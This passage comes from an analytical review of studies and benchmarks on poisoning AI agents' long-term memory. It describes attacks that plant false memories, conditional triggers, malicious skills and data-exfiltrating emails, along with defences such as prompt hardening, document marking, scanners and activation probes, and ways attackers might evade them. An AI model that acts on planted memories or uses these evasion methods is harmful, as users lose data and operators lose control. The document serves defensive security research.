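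Unlike the FARMA study, this study reports no control in which the same sessions ran with a clean memory. An assistant asked about kitchen mixers might recommend a famous brand anyway, and the judge could attribute this to a planted preference. The missing control matters less for action goals, because an agent is unlikely to upload files to a stranger's address by coincidence.

The study tested each planted memory in only one later session, so it doesn't measure how much harm the memory would do over months of use. Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring this by following a poisoned memory through a sequence of sessions.

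### From 60 per cent to 3 per cent

The study's best-known result is that false memories led to harmful agent actions in 60 to 89 per cent of cases, but Pulipaka and colleagues describe this range in three different ways. In the full paper's abstract, it is a share of successful retrievals, which matches their table. In the introduction, it is the rate at which later sessions retrieve the memories. In the abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, it is a share of successful injections, but the range calculated that way would be about 56 to 85 per cent.

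None of these descriptions mentions that the range covers only related tasks. Across related and unrelated tasks combined, the agents acted on the false memory in 45.5 per cent of sessions. More importantly, the range doesn't account for whether the model would have stored the memory at all. For related action tasks where the model writes its own memory, the table shows the product of the three rates beside the end-to-end rate that the team reports in an appendix.

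| Model | Injection | Retrieval | Usage | Product | Reported end-to-end rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 78.9% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 69.4% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 56.6% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 63.1% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 67.3% | Not reported |

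End to end, the attack is about 18 times as likely to succeed on DeepSeek as on Claude, although their usage rates are fairly similar, at 80 and 60 per cent respectively. Taking 60 per cent as Claude's risk from this attack would overestimate it twentyfold.

The reported rates run from 3.0 to 66.0 per cent. Claude's 3.0 per cent is three successes in 100 cases, so the exact 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.6 to 8.5 per cent. All three memories that Claude stored in those cases led to a harmful action. Three cases are too few to show that a usage rate of 60 per cent is too low, but they don't suggest that the memories Claude accepts are harmless.

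Most products are close to the reported rates, but GPT-5.4's is 16 points above its reported rate. The appendix calculation used injection rates of 81 and 79 per cent for its two sets of 100 goals, while the main table lists 97.0 per cent for what should be the same 200 goals. The team presumably used a different run or version of the attack. GPT-5.4 therefore ranks first by product but third by reported rate.

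For behaviour goals on related subjects, the reported rates run from 41.0 per cent on GPT-5.4 to 73.9 per cent on Gemini, with Claude at 52.0 per cent. Claude's resistance is therefore largely confined to memories containing plainly harmful requests, and it was much more likely to accept a memory that the user liked a certain brand.

The usage rate is still useful because it estimates what would happen if a future attack got past Claude's defences at the writing stage. That is why the team measured it on memories that Claude would currently refuse. It helps developers decide where to add a second safeguard, but users need the end-to-end rate to judge how worried to be.

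### The test on live products

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested 25 cases on each of four live products. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The Gemini result appears only in the appendix.

The team chose cases in which the attack had already worked on the same model in the laboratory, so these results are not success rates. For example, the attack worked in all six of the Claude action cases, although Claude had accepted only 6.5 per cent of action memories in the main test. The live test does show that the laboratory setups resemble the real products, which matters because some of the setups rely on leaked prompts. The match is weakest for Gemini, which in some runs replied that it could not save memories and in others reported saving one that never appeared.

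### Instructions and markings as a defence

The simplest defence is to tell the model not to save memories based only on a document. Adding protective instructions like this to a model's standing instructions is called prompt hardening. The team tried two versions, their own short paragraph and a longer text refined by GEPA, an automatic optimiser that studies failures and revises the instructions. A third defence, often called spotlighting, marks where the untrusted document starts and ends and reminds the model not to treat anything inside it as a command. The fourth combined the markings with the short paragraph.

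The table shows injection rates for behaviour goals, with the original attack before the arrow and the adapted attack after it.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude | Gemini | Kimi | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short paragraph | 96.8 → 93.2 | 94.6 → 90.4 | 21.0 → 6.6 | 0 → 0 | 86.6 → 98.8 | 89.4 → 96.6 |
| Optimised text | 0 → 2.6 | 1.2 → 15.2 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 6.2 → 64.6 | 0.4 → 25.2 |
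| Marked document | 69.6 → 84.0 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4.8 → 3.2 | 78.8 → 67.4 |
| Marking and short paragraph | 16.0 → 26.4 | 1.8 → 2.6 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.2 | 3.4 → 3.0 | 68.2 → 56.4 |

The body of the paper gives 21.8 per cent for DeepSeek with the optimised text under the adapted attack, but both tables with this result give 25.2 per cent.

The same short paragraph cut Gemini's rate from 88.6 per cent to zero but barely changed GPT-5.4's. Kimi's failure with the optimised text is striking because the optimiser had been run on an earlier Kimi model. Results on 200 documents in 20 other languages were similar, with Kimi's rate rising from 7.5 to 55.5 per cent under the optimised text.

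Pulipaka and colleagues conclude that instructions and markings don't protect every model or withstand adaptation. The table supports this, since each defence lets through more than 60 per cent of attacks on at least one model. But an operator usually runs one model and can choose the defence that suits it. With the best defence for each model, the more successful of the two attacks gets through at most 3.4 per cent of the time on every model except DeepSeek.

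The adapted attack seems too weak for that result to be reassuring. The paper contains only one adapted text, described as tuned for marked documents, so the team seems not to have tuned a separate attack to each defence. They also developed the text on a small stand-in model, and it did worse than the original in 7 of the 24 comparisons in the table.

In a further experiment, the team varied only the position of the attack text in a marked document. For behaviour goals, Kimi's injection rate ranged from 3 to 61 per cent, and GPT-5.5's from 3 to 8 per cent. The 3.2 per cent for Kimi in the table therefore reflects one placement, and the defence would have appeared to fail with most of the others. The team didn't repeat this experiment for Claude or Gemini. Their rates of zero are based on 500 cases each, which is enough to put the true rate for these particular attacks below about 0.7 per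 cent, but a better attack might succeed more often.

Prompt hardening appeared to interfere little with legitimate requests to save memories. With either version, the models saved a memory in at least 98.6 per cent of cases when users directly asked them to, and the saved content matched the request in 95.1 per cent. The study gives no rate without a defence for comparison. The requests also came without a document, so they didn't include the difficult case, in which a user uploads a CV and asks the assistant to remember its contents. Markings could not be tested this way because there was no document to mark.

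All of these results are for models that write their own memories. The study reports no results for defenses when a separate model manages the memories. That model would need protecting too.

### Scanning documents before the assistant reads them

A document scanner is a separate model that checks a document for planted instructions and reports where they begin and end, so that the system can remove them before passing on the rest. The team tested five openly available models on 900 documents, using ten attack texts aimed at memory and ten better-known general ones. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, detected at least 99.9 per cent of the attacks and located between 95.5 and 98.5 per cent of them. The smallest detected between 67.5 and 85.5 per cent. None of the scanners flagged a clean document.

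If the scanners checked clean versions of all 900 documents, the upper limit of the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for the false-positive rate is about 0.4 per cent. At that rate, a service that handles 100,000 documents a day, 10 of them poisoned, could have up to 400 false alarms a day. The harmless documents hardest to classify correctly would be those that legitimately contain instructions for an AI system, such as the guidance files that developers write for coding agents.

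To be credited with locating an attack, a scanner only had to give a beginning and an end that roughly matched the true ones. The team did not run the assistants on the cleaned documents to see whether any attack text left behind still worked.

The test attacks were mostly conspicuous, and the scanner's instructions mention several of the patterns they used. Pulipaka and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knows about the scanner. Such an attacker might make the text read less like a command, but that could make it much less effective. In the experiment with 20 wordings, the two styles least like a command got into memory in at most 8.3 per cent of cases on average, on each of three models. A scanner can miss some false statements and still be useful if those statements rarely get stored. The team didn't measure this trade-off between evading the scanner and getting into memory.

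### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each layer computes long lists of numbers called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect something from those numbers, in this case a planted memory request. It doesn't require a second language model and can run before the assistant saves anything.

The usual score for such a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned document a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best single-layer probes scored between 0.93 and 0.99 on six openly available models, after training on versions of only 125 documents. The main study used six other models. Probing requires access to a model's internals,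 which the companies behind GPT, Claude and Gemini have but outside researchers don't.

An AUROC is a poor guide to how many false alarms a detector would raise in practice. If the scores of clean and poisoned documents follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 that catches 90 per cent of poisoned documents would also flag about 15 per cent of clean ones. With an AUROC of 0.99, it would flag about 2 per cent. In the service with 100,000 documents a day, the probes would raise about 15,000 or 2,200 false alarms for nine poisoned documents caught. They might work as a first stage that uses little compute and sends suspicious documents to a scanner, but they would raise too many false alarms to block documents on their own.

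It is also unclear what the probes detect. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that they detect how the model processes a request to write to memory, not just the wording of the text. Yet one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, never saved a false memory in these tests, and probes on it still scored as high as 0.986. The probes therefore detect that the attack text is present, whether or not the model saves the false memory. If the poisoned documents all contained much the same text, a classifier that read only the words might do equally well, but the team reports no such comparison.

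Moving the attack text within the document barely changed the probes' scores, which is encouraging given how much the same change weakened the markings on Kimi. But the study did not test the probes on attack wordings absent from their training data, or against an attacker who tries to avoid detection. If a model's weights are public, an attacker could train a similar probe and reword the text until the probe no longer flagged it.

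## Two benchmarks that compare types of memory attack

Most studies tested one kind of attack, each on different agents, so they show little about which kinds an agent resists best. Two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 put several kinds through the same tests. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), by Dash, Ge and colleagues, presents MPBench, in which an outsider plants text in something the agent reads. *MemPoison* skips that stage by putting false records directly into memory, then measures how ten language models answer later questions.

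### Four routes into memory and six kinds of attack

Dash and colleagues distinguish four routes by which agents write to long-term memory:

- Explicit instruction: the agent reads a text that tells it to save something, and does so.
- Standing policy: the agent's permanent instructions tell it to save whatever seems useful, and it judges new material by that rule.
- Summarising: when a session ends or grows too long for the context, the agent condenses it and stores the summary.
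- Turning a task into a procedure: after finishing an unfamiliar task, the agent writes down the steps as a reusable skill.

An explicit instruction determines what the agent stores. On the other three routes, the model decides what to store, so the attacker has to make a false claim look worth keeping. A poisoned skill could do the most damage, because the agent carries out its steps instead of just consulting them. Some agents also revise their skills after each use and treat any step that caused no error as proven, which could entrench a malicious step. MPBench doesn't measure this effect, because it tests each record in only one later session.

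The benchmark has six attack classes:

- Plain command: outside text orders the agent to save something.
- Conditional command: the order takes effect only after the user gives a certain ordinary reply.
- Repetition: a claim recurs in the material, so that a summary treats it as important.
- False fact: an invented policy or user detail looks like useful information.
- False precedent: an invented account describes a past task that supposedly went well.
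- Malicious skill: a task contains a harmful step, which the agent copies into a procedure.

The two kinds of command use the explicit route, repetition uses summarising, false facts and precedents use the standing policy, and malicious skills use the procedure route. Dash and colleagues call commands and repetition strong-signal attacks, because their text contains a visible pattern, usually a command, that a filter could find. False facts, false precedents and malicious skills are weak-signal attacks, which look like ordinary information or experience. FARMA's forged notes would also count as weak-signal. Repetition fits the strong-signal label less well than commands do, because some repetition attacks contain no command.

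### What OpenClaw and Hermes stored

The team tested two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on the model GPT-OSS-120B. Each class had 600 cases, except malicious skills, which had 240 and applied only to Hermes. In each case, the agent did a task that exposed it to the attacker's text, and an LLM judge then searched its memory for the attacker's instruction. In a new session, the agent received a related request, and the judge decided whether the response reflected that instruction.

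Dash and colleagues use "attack success rate" (ASR) for the share of cases in which the agent stored the instruction, which other studies call the injection rate. Their "retrieval success rate" (RSR) is the share of stored instructions that affected the later response, so it covers use as well as retrieval. The table adds the end-to-end rate, which is the product of the two.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: ASR | OpenClaw: RSR | OpenClaw: end to end | Hermes: ASR | Hermes: RSR | Hermes: end to end |
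|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 86.33% | 36.8% |
| Conditional command | 67.89% | 13.79% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 92.76% | 70.5% |
| Repetition | 45.10% | 11.31% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 69.86% | 59.5% |
| False fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 42.12% | 27.2% |
| False precedent | 31.67% | 11.72% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 35.45% | 26.0% |
| Malicious skill | – | – | – | 58.33% | 61.67% | 36.0% |
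| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 5.3% | 66.67% | 64.70% | 42.7% |

The paper's main results are an average ASR of 50.46 per cent and an average RSR of 41.05 per cent. Each average is the midpoint between two very different agents and isn't representative of either. End to end, the attacks succeeded eight times as often on Hermes as on OpenClaw.

Weak-signal attacks on Hermes succeeded end to end in about 30 per cent of cases, and strong-signal attacks in about 56 per cent. The agent stored the two at similar rates, averaging 65 and 68 per cent, but acted on the weak-signal records much less often. The paper describes weak-signal attacks as nearly as effective as strong-signal ones, which is true of storage but not of end-to-end success.

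Plain commands got into memory less often than any other class on Hermes, and less often than every class except false facts on OpenClaw. In many of the tests, the agent had instructions to treat outside material as untrusted, and an explicit order to save something is probably the easiest thing for a model to reject on those grounds.

Some of the OpenClaw figures are uncertain. An ASR of 8.33 per cent for false facts means about 50 stored records, of which about three affected a later response. The exact 95 per cent interval for 3 in 50 is 1.3 to 16.5 per cent, so this class may not differ from false precedents in RSR. The paper also describes no follow-up sessions with clean memory, so some responses that matched the attacker's aim might have occurred without the poisoned memory.

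For email, Slack and web tasks, the researchers gave the agent the attacker's text in a labelled block instead of letting it fetch the text with a tool. They write that this doesn't affect the agent's behaviour, though they also list it as a limitation. But marking documents as untrusted nearly stopped Pulipaka and colleagues' original attack on Kimi, so real agents that receive such material without a label may be easier to poison than MPBench suggests.

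### Are agents that write and retrieve more easier to poison?

Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve memory more freely are "proportionally easier to poison". They point out that Hermes has a more permissive policy than OpenClaw on what to save, and that it summarises its memory once it reaches 2,200 characters, a limit that an attacker's text can easily reach. Hermes also copies its stored memory into its standing instructions at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves a record only if the agent decides to search for it.

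Two agents can't establish a proportion, since a straight line fits any two points. OpenClaw and Hermes also differ in more than their memory. The team inferred from each agent's design how freely it writes to memory, and didn't measure how often it saved or retrieved anything in ordinary use. Running both agents on MPBench's 2,997 harmless examples, some of which contain information worth saving, would have provided a measure. The paper presents the result as a tension between usefulness and security, but it doesn't report how well either agent did its ordinary work.

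The claim about retrieval is still plausible. Hermes has its whole memory in context, so its RSR is in effect a usage rate. If the same model on OpenClaw followed the records it saw equally often, OpenClaw must have retrieved only about a quarter of them. Yang and colleagues' results also support the claim. Usage rates were almost equal on four of their five memory systems, and attacks succeeded in more tasks when retrieval rates were higher.

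The evidence on writing is weaker. If the policy on what to save explained the difference, the two agents should differ most on the attacks that depend on that policy. They do for false facts, which Hermes stored almost eight times as often as OpenClaw. But Hermes stored false precedents, which use the same route, 2.3 times as often, and the ratio is the same for plain commands. The two agents hardly differ on conditional commands. Changing only the saving policy of one agent would test the claim much better.

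### What prompt-injection defences caught

Dash and colleagues also tested four defences designed against prompt injection. PIGuard is a small classifier, and PromptArmor uses a Llama model with 70 billion parameters as a guard. DataFilter and CommandSans are meant to remove instructions from text. They then retrained or adapted three of the four defences for memory poisoning.

| Defence | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught | Harmless items flagged |
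|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.67% | 18.34% | 0.33% |
| DataFilter | 28.86% | 10.74% | 53.33% |
| CommandSans | 68.33% | 28.34% | 45.00% |
| PromptArmor | 84.44% | 42.50% | 1.00% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48.33% | 46.66% | 5.33% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 72.78% | 43.33% | 8.67% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74.45% | 42.34% | 2.67% |

Before retraining, each of the four caught strong-signal attacks at roughly two to three times the rate of weak-signal ones. DataFilter flagged harmless items more than twice as often as malicious ones, so a flag from it is evidence that an item is harmless. A fairer test of DataFilter and CommandSans would check whether the text they cleaned still poisoned the agent's memory.

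Nearly all these percentages correspond to whole numbers of items in a set of 180 strong-signal attacks, 120 weak-signal attacks and 300 harmless items, so the team probably used only a tenth of the benchmark. PromptArmor's false-positive rate would then be 3 in 300, with an exact 95 per cent interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 per cent. Even at the lower end of that range, most of its alarms would be false where attacks are rare.

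According to the table, PromptArmor caught 42.5 per cent of the weak-signal attacks while flagging 1 per cent of the harmless items, which contradicts the paper's description of these attacks as indistinguishable from legitimate content. Many of the attacks must have differed detectably from the harmless items, perhaps because they recommended skipping a security check or gave an unfamiliar web address. PromptArmor runs on the same Llama model that the team used to write the test cases, which may have helped or hindered it.

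Dash and colleagues say that retraining brought no meaningful improvement, and suggest that the weakness is structural. That is fair for PromptArmor, which became slightly worse when adapted. But PIGuard's detection of weak-signal attacks rose from 18 to 47 per cent, though it also raised more false alarms, and CommandSans improved on every measure, cutting its false-positive rate from 45 to 9 per cent. The abstract also overstates the problem when it says existing defences "fail to cover" memory poisoning, since one filter caught 84 per cent of strong-signal attacks. The team did not run the agents with any of the defences in place, so the effect on end-to-end success is unknown.

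### Ten models with false records in memory

The *MemPoison* benchmark has 1,227 cases. Each consists of some correct background records, one or more false ones and a later question, such as where to send a report. The models tested range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5. They took no actions, although the paper calls them agents. Each model received the question and the three stored records that shared the most words with the question, and gave a short answer.

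Every case ran with and without the false records. The models answered correctly in 91 to 97 per cent of cases without the false records, and gave the attacker's answer in 55 to 67 per cent with them. The paper calls this second figure the behavioural corruption rate. GPT-5 had the highest accuracy without false records and also the highest corruption rate, so accuracy on clean memory is weak evidence of resistance to false memory.

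The comparison with clean memory makes this result more convincing than several earlier ones. Almost no model gave the attacker's answer without the false records, so chance can't explain the corruption. When the researchers removed the false records from the context and asked again, 89 to 96 per cent of the corrupted answers became correct.

The exact rate is less certain. A program scored the answers by comparing their words with the correct answer and the attacker's. Two people also labelled 800 answers, and the program marked as corrupted all 193 that both considered corrupted, but also 63 that both considered ambiguous. If that sample is representative, about a quarter of the answers counted as corrupted are borderline, and counting only clear cases would lower the average corruption rate from 62.6 per cent to about 47 per cent.

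The cases have three levels of difficulty. In direct attacks (L1), a single record is harmful in itself, such as one that replaces a correct address with a false one. In split attacks (L2), several records cause harm only in combination. In dormant attacks (L3), a record has no effect until a later task meets a certain condition. The average corruption rates were 45.4 per cent for direct attacks, 51.7 per cent for split attacks and 76.7 per cent for dormant attacks. Dormant attacks may work best because they can pass for legitimate exceptions to a rule, whereas a direct attack contradicts a correct record that the model may also see.

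These rates also depend on how reviewers selected the cases. They examined 2,575 candidates, rejected 1,007 and sent 726 back for major revision. Many split attacks needed revision because their records did not reliably produce the intended harm. The rate for split attacks therefore describes cases chosen or revised to work, and most such attacks would probably succeed less often.

### Harm spread over several records

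Suppose a firm's assistant has saved two notes. One places a client in the fast-track group, and the other exempts fast-track invoices from a second signature. Both are ordinary business information, and either could be true. Together they lead the assistant to skip the second signature on that client's invoices.

A filter that examines one record at a time can stop this only by rejecting at least one of the notes. But each note is harmless on its own, so the filter would also have to reject it from every memory where it is true and useful.

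Checking combinations of records when the agent writes to memory soon becomes impractical. A store of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, and whether a group is harmful can depend on a task that nobody has requested yet. When the agent retrieves three records for a known task, there is only one set to examine. Even a defence that checks records at retrieval may miss a harmful combination if it treats them separately. A-MemGuard, for example, works out what the agent would do from each record alone. *MemPoison* did not test A-MemGuard.

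However, split attacks fail if any necessary record is missing. If a defence has an independent 40 per cent chance of removing each malicious record, a single-record attack survives 60 per cent of the time and a two-record attack only 36 per cent. Under the defences that work at the writing stage, 38.6 per cent of split attacks got all their records stored but failed because the model didn't retrieve them all together. When the model did retrieve them all together, the attacks influenced the answer in 83.6 per cent of cases.

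### Twelve defences and what they cost

The table gives averages over the ten models. Ordinary accuracy comes from the runs without false records.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | Corruption, all attacks | Direct | Split | Dormant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.40% | 62.55% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources | 93.98% | 52.42% | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
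| Check for conflict with trusted records | 93.71% | 20.09% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Filter for unusual records | 94.02% | 43.39% | 41.07% | 20.41% | 54.07% |
| These three together | 93.77% | 10.70% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |
| PromptGuard | 93.27% | 27.65% | 12.57% | 30.38% | 35.11% |
| LLM judge at the writing stage | 93.81% | 17.84% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| EraseAndCheck | 93.12% | 27.67% | 10.78% | 30.49% | 36.12% |
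| SmoothLLM | 93.20% | 26.30% | 8.64% | 29.30% | 35.09% |
| Fluency filter | 61.28% | 59.14% | 50.92% | 45.57% | 69.34% |
| Adjusted fluency filter | 93.15% | 30.47% | 20.72% | 28.12% | 36.97% |
| Input moderation | 93.60% | 30.82% | 14.74% | 31.63% | 39.63% |
| Memory sanitisation | 92.98% | 27.27% | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% |

The paper concludes that defences at the writing stage handle direct attacks well but don't reliably stop split and dormant ones. The check for conflicts, for example, reduced corruption from direct attacks by 89 per cent, but from split attacks by only 56 per cent and from dormant attacks by 64 per cent. Such a check has little to detect in a split attack, which doesn't openly contradict anything.

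In contrast, two other defences, ranking less trusted sources lower and the filter for unusual records, worked best against split attacks. The ranking reduced corruption from split attacks by two thirds but hardly affected direct or dormant attacks. Both defences presumably worked by keeping one necessary record out of the context, which made the rest useless. This may be why the combination of three simple methods did best, leaving a corruption rate of 10.7 per cent.

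Input moderation and memory sanitisation are adapted from the defence by Sunil and colleagues, which did poorly in their own tests. Here, memory sanitisation more than halved corruption and lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, so the basic idea may be better than the original implementation. The unadjusted fluency filter clearly failed. It lowered accuracy by 33 points and made direct attacks slightly more successful, perhaps because it discarded correct records that would have contradicted the false ones.

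Except for that filter, the defences barely reduce ordinary accuracy, but this is a poor measure of how much they interfere with legitimate use. The study reports no false-positive rate for any of them. The runs behind the accuracy figures contained only background records, which the conflict check automatically admits as trusted. A check that rejected every record from users, tools and other agents would have stopped all the attacks and scored the same ordinary accuracy, but it would also have prevented the agent from learning anything new.

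The tests do not include genuine changes, such as a user moving her account to another bank. The new record then contradicts an older trusted one, just as a direct attack does. The conflict check also treats wording that announces a change as a warning sign, so it might reject many such updates. Because the other defences could examine the background records, their accuracy figures show that they rarely lost essential ones. However, those records seldom resemble the updates that are hardest to tell from an attack.

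The team followed good practice by setting the thresholds on separate clean data, but they did not adapt the attacks to the defences. The 10.7 per cent therefore applies to attackers who don't know what defences are in place.

### Tools, other agents and larger memories

The paper describes records from tools and other agents as a more serious threat than records from users. Their average corruption rates were 63.8 and 63.9 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent for user input. Nine of the ten models showed this pattern, but GLM-4-32B was more vulnerable to user input.

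A gap of three points is small, and the mix of cases could explain it. Dormant attacks succeeded about 31 points more often than direct ones, so a source whose share of dormant cases was 10 percentage points higher, and whose share of direct cases was 10 points lower, would score about three points higher for that reason alone. The undefended tests also stored every false record automatically, so they don't show which source can most easily get a record stored. That may be the more important difference between a user and a web page.

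The main tests used very small memories. In a further experiment, GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B answered questions using two real memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, which held between 50 and 500 earlier records. Increasing the number of records from 50 to 500 reduced corruption by 11 to 25 points, depending on the model and system, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 8 points. At 500 records, the corruption rate was still 39 to 44 per cent. Only about a tenth of the earlier records concerned the same field as the question, so a store with more records from that field might have further reduced the effect of the false ones.

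The retrieval method made at least as much difference as the size of the memory. The tests above used both keyword search and embeddings. When Mem0 searched by embeddings alone, corruption at 500 records fell to about 21 per cent, roughly half the rate with the combined search, and ordinary accuracy improved in all six combinations of model and memory size. Few defences in either benchmark both reduce attacks and improve ordinary work. However, the result covers only one memory system, and an attacker who knew the retrieval method could tailor records to it.

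### Where the benchmarks agree, and why their rates don't compare

In both benchmarks, filters missed more attacks when the harm was harder to see in the text. MPBench compares attacks that contain visible commands with weak-signal attacks, which look like ordinary content, while *MemPoison*'s difficulty levels depend on whether the harm needs other records or a later condition. *MemPoison* reviewers kept a case only if its false records looked harmless, so nearly all its attacks would probably count as weak-signal in MPBench. In both, the way an agent retrieves memory also strongly affected how dangerous a false record was.

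Their percentages measure different stages under different conditions:

| | MPBench | *MemPoison* |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the false record | The agent decides | The researchers store it, unless a defence blocks it |
| Main rate | Share of attacks stored | Share of later answers that match the attacker's aim |
| Systems tested | Two agents on one model | Ten models in one simple setup |
| Source of the false record | Outside content | Users, tools and other agents |
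| Scoring | LLM judge | Word comparison |
| Comparison with clean memory | None described | In every case |

MPBench's 50.46 per cent and *MemPoison*'s 62.55 per cent therefore don't show that either set of attacks is more effective. The RSR is the closest counterpart to the corruption rate, and Hermes's 64.70 per cent is similar, but the test conditions differ. Hermes sees its whole memory, while the models in *MemPoison* saw three records, often including a correct one. Multiplying MPBench's storage rates by the corruption rate would not give a valid end-to-end rate either, because OpenClaw and Hermes stored different records from those that *MemPoison* planted.

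## An email assistant under adaptive attack, and what its defences cost

In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated email assistant with defences in place, adapted their attacks to those defences, and measured which everyday tasks each defence prevented. They call the attack Trojan Hippo, after the Trojan Horse and the hippocampus, the part of the brain responsible for long-term memory. By contrast, the *MemPoison* benchmark did not adapt its attacks to the defences it tested, and MPBench did not run its agents with a defence in place.

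### The assistant and its four memories

The assistant can read and search an inbox and send, reply to and forward emails. The attacker is an outsider who can only send email to the user. They know the assistant's standing instructions, tools and type of memory, but can't see the model's weights, the stored records or the conversations. Das and colleagues consider this realistic because an attacker could build a copy of a public product and experiment on it.

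In each test, the assistant reads an inbox that contains the attacker's email. After a number of harmless sessions, the user asks for help with money, health, a legal matter, tax or identity documents, and includes personal details. The attack succeeds if the assistant emails the attacker all the personal data in that message, even if some of it is reworded. This measures end-to-end success, and sending only half of the data counts as a failure.

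In the paper's example run, the user asks the assistant to read out the unread emails word for word, which brings the attacker's whole text into the conversation. An assistant that only summarised the inbox might store less of it.

The team tested four kinds of memory:

- Explicit list: the assistant saves entries with a tool when the user asks it to remember something, and the whole list goes into the context every time.
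- Mem0, which again uses a separate model to write records: the system retrieves the ten closest facts for each new message.
- Text chunks: the system cuts past conversations into pieces of 512 characters and retrieves the eight closest by embedding. The paper calls this RAG, short for retrieval-augmented generation.
- Full history: past conversations stay in the context until it is full, and then the oldest text drops out.

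### Adapted attacks, tested on new cases

Current models resist many crude injections, so a fixed set of attack texts soon goes out of date and makes defences look stronger than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their success rates were above 90 per cent against most of the defences, although most had near-zero rates in their original evaluations. Das and colleagues therefore used an automatic search to produce a separate attack email for each combination of subject, memory and defence.

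Such a search may find a text that works only with the names, amounts and phrasing it was tuned on. To rule this out, the team searched using one case per subject and measured the reported rates only on four others, which had different wording and personal details. The rates show that an attack carries over to other users' details, but not that it would work on a different assistant. The search also had a limited budget, so a low rate is not an upper limit on how often an attack could succeed.

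### Success without a defence

The table gives success rates after 100 harmless sessions.

| Model | Explicit list | Mem0 | Text chunks | Full history | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 80% | 85% | 100% | 5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 15% | 85% | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-5, attacks tuned on GPT-5-mini | 5% | 0% | 70% | 35% | 0% |

The paper's headline range of 85 to 100 per cent is a best case for the attacker, because it uses the most vulnerable memory for each model. Both figures are averages over the five subjects. Across all four memories, the average is 87.5 per cent for Gemini and 60 per cent for GPT-5-mini. The paper's conclusion presents the range as if it held for every memory, but the table includes a figure of 15 per cent.

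Tuning attacks on GPT-5 was too expensive, so the team used untuned ones, and the success rates for that model are probably minimums. The drop from 85 per cent to zero on Mem0 suggests that an attack can depend heavily on tuning for the particular model.

According to the paper, each figure for the two main models averages 60 runs, from five subjects, four cases and three repeats. The breakdown by subject suggests fewer, because every rate for a single subject is 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. Four results per subject would give only these values, while twelve would normally also give values such as 33 or 58 per cent. Either the three repeats always gave the same result, or each figure comes from 20 results. With 20 results, the exact 95 per cent confidence interval for a rate of 85 per cent is 62 to 97 per cent, and an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 17 per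 cent. With 60 independent runs, that upper limit would be 6 per cent.

The runs on each subject also share one attack email. On Gemini with Mem0, the attack succeeded in every run for four subjects and in none for identity documents. The 80 per cent success rate therefore mostly reflects the search finding an email that worked for four of the five subjects. On GPT-5-mini with an explicit list, all the successes concerned tax.

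On Gemini, the attack's success rate was already high directly after the poisoning and stayed high through 100 harmless sessions, varying without a clear trend. The order of the sessions mattered a good deal. When the team reshuffled them 20 times, the attack on full-history memory reached 100 per cent in 14 trials and did much worse in the other six. With text chunks, the standard deviation was 43 points. The largest possible standard deviation for a percentage is about 50, so most trials must have ended near one extreme or the other. Some figures in the table might have been quite different with another order of sessions.

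A hundred sessions can also contain fairly little text. With full-history memory, Gemini could recall none of the user's facts after about a million tokens of other material. An attack text would presumably drop out of the context at the same point, so the 100 sessions were probably short enough for it to remain there.

An operator who checked only whether the assistant completed the user's task would have noticed little. Gemini did so in 90 per cent of attacked runs with three of the four memories, the same share as with no memory, and in 77.5 per cent with the fourth, the explicit list.

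### What each defence blocks

Das and colleagues tested four defences based on established security principles. None of them tries to recognise a malicious text.

*Storing only the user's messages* follows the principle of accepting input only from trusted sources. The system passes only what the user typed to memory, not the assistant's answers or tool outputs, so the attacker's email should never reach the store. This assumes that users don't bring in hostile text themselves, for example by pasting an email into the chat. The team did not apply this defence to the explicit list, because the assistant saves entries there itself and the attacker's text could still influence what it saves.

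*No saving after outside content* keeps untrusted data from mixing with trusted data in the memory store. As soon as the assistant opens the inbox, the system sets a flag and saves nothing to memory for the rest of the session, including anything the user says. The defence assumes that developers have listed every tool that can return an outsider's text. If they forget the calendar, where strangers may be able to send invitations, an attacker could use an invitation to get text into memory.

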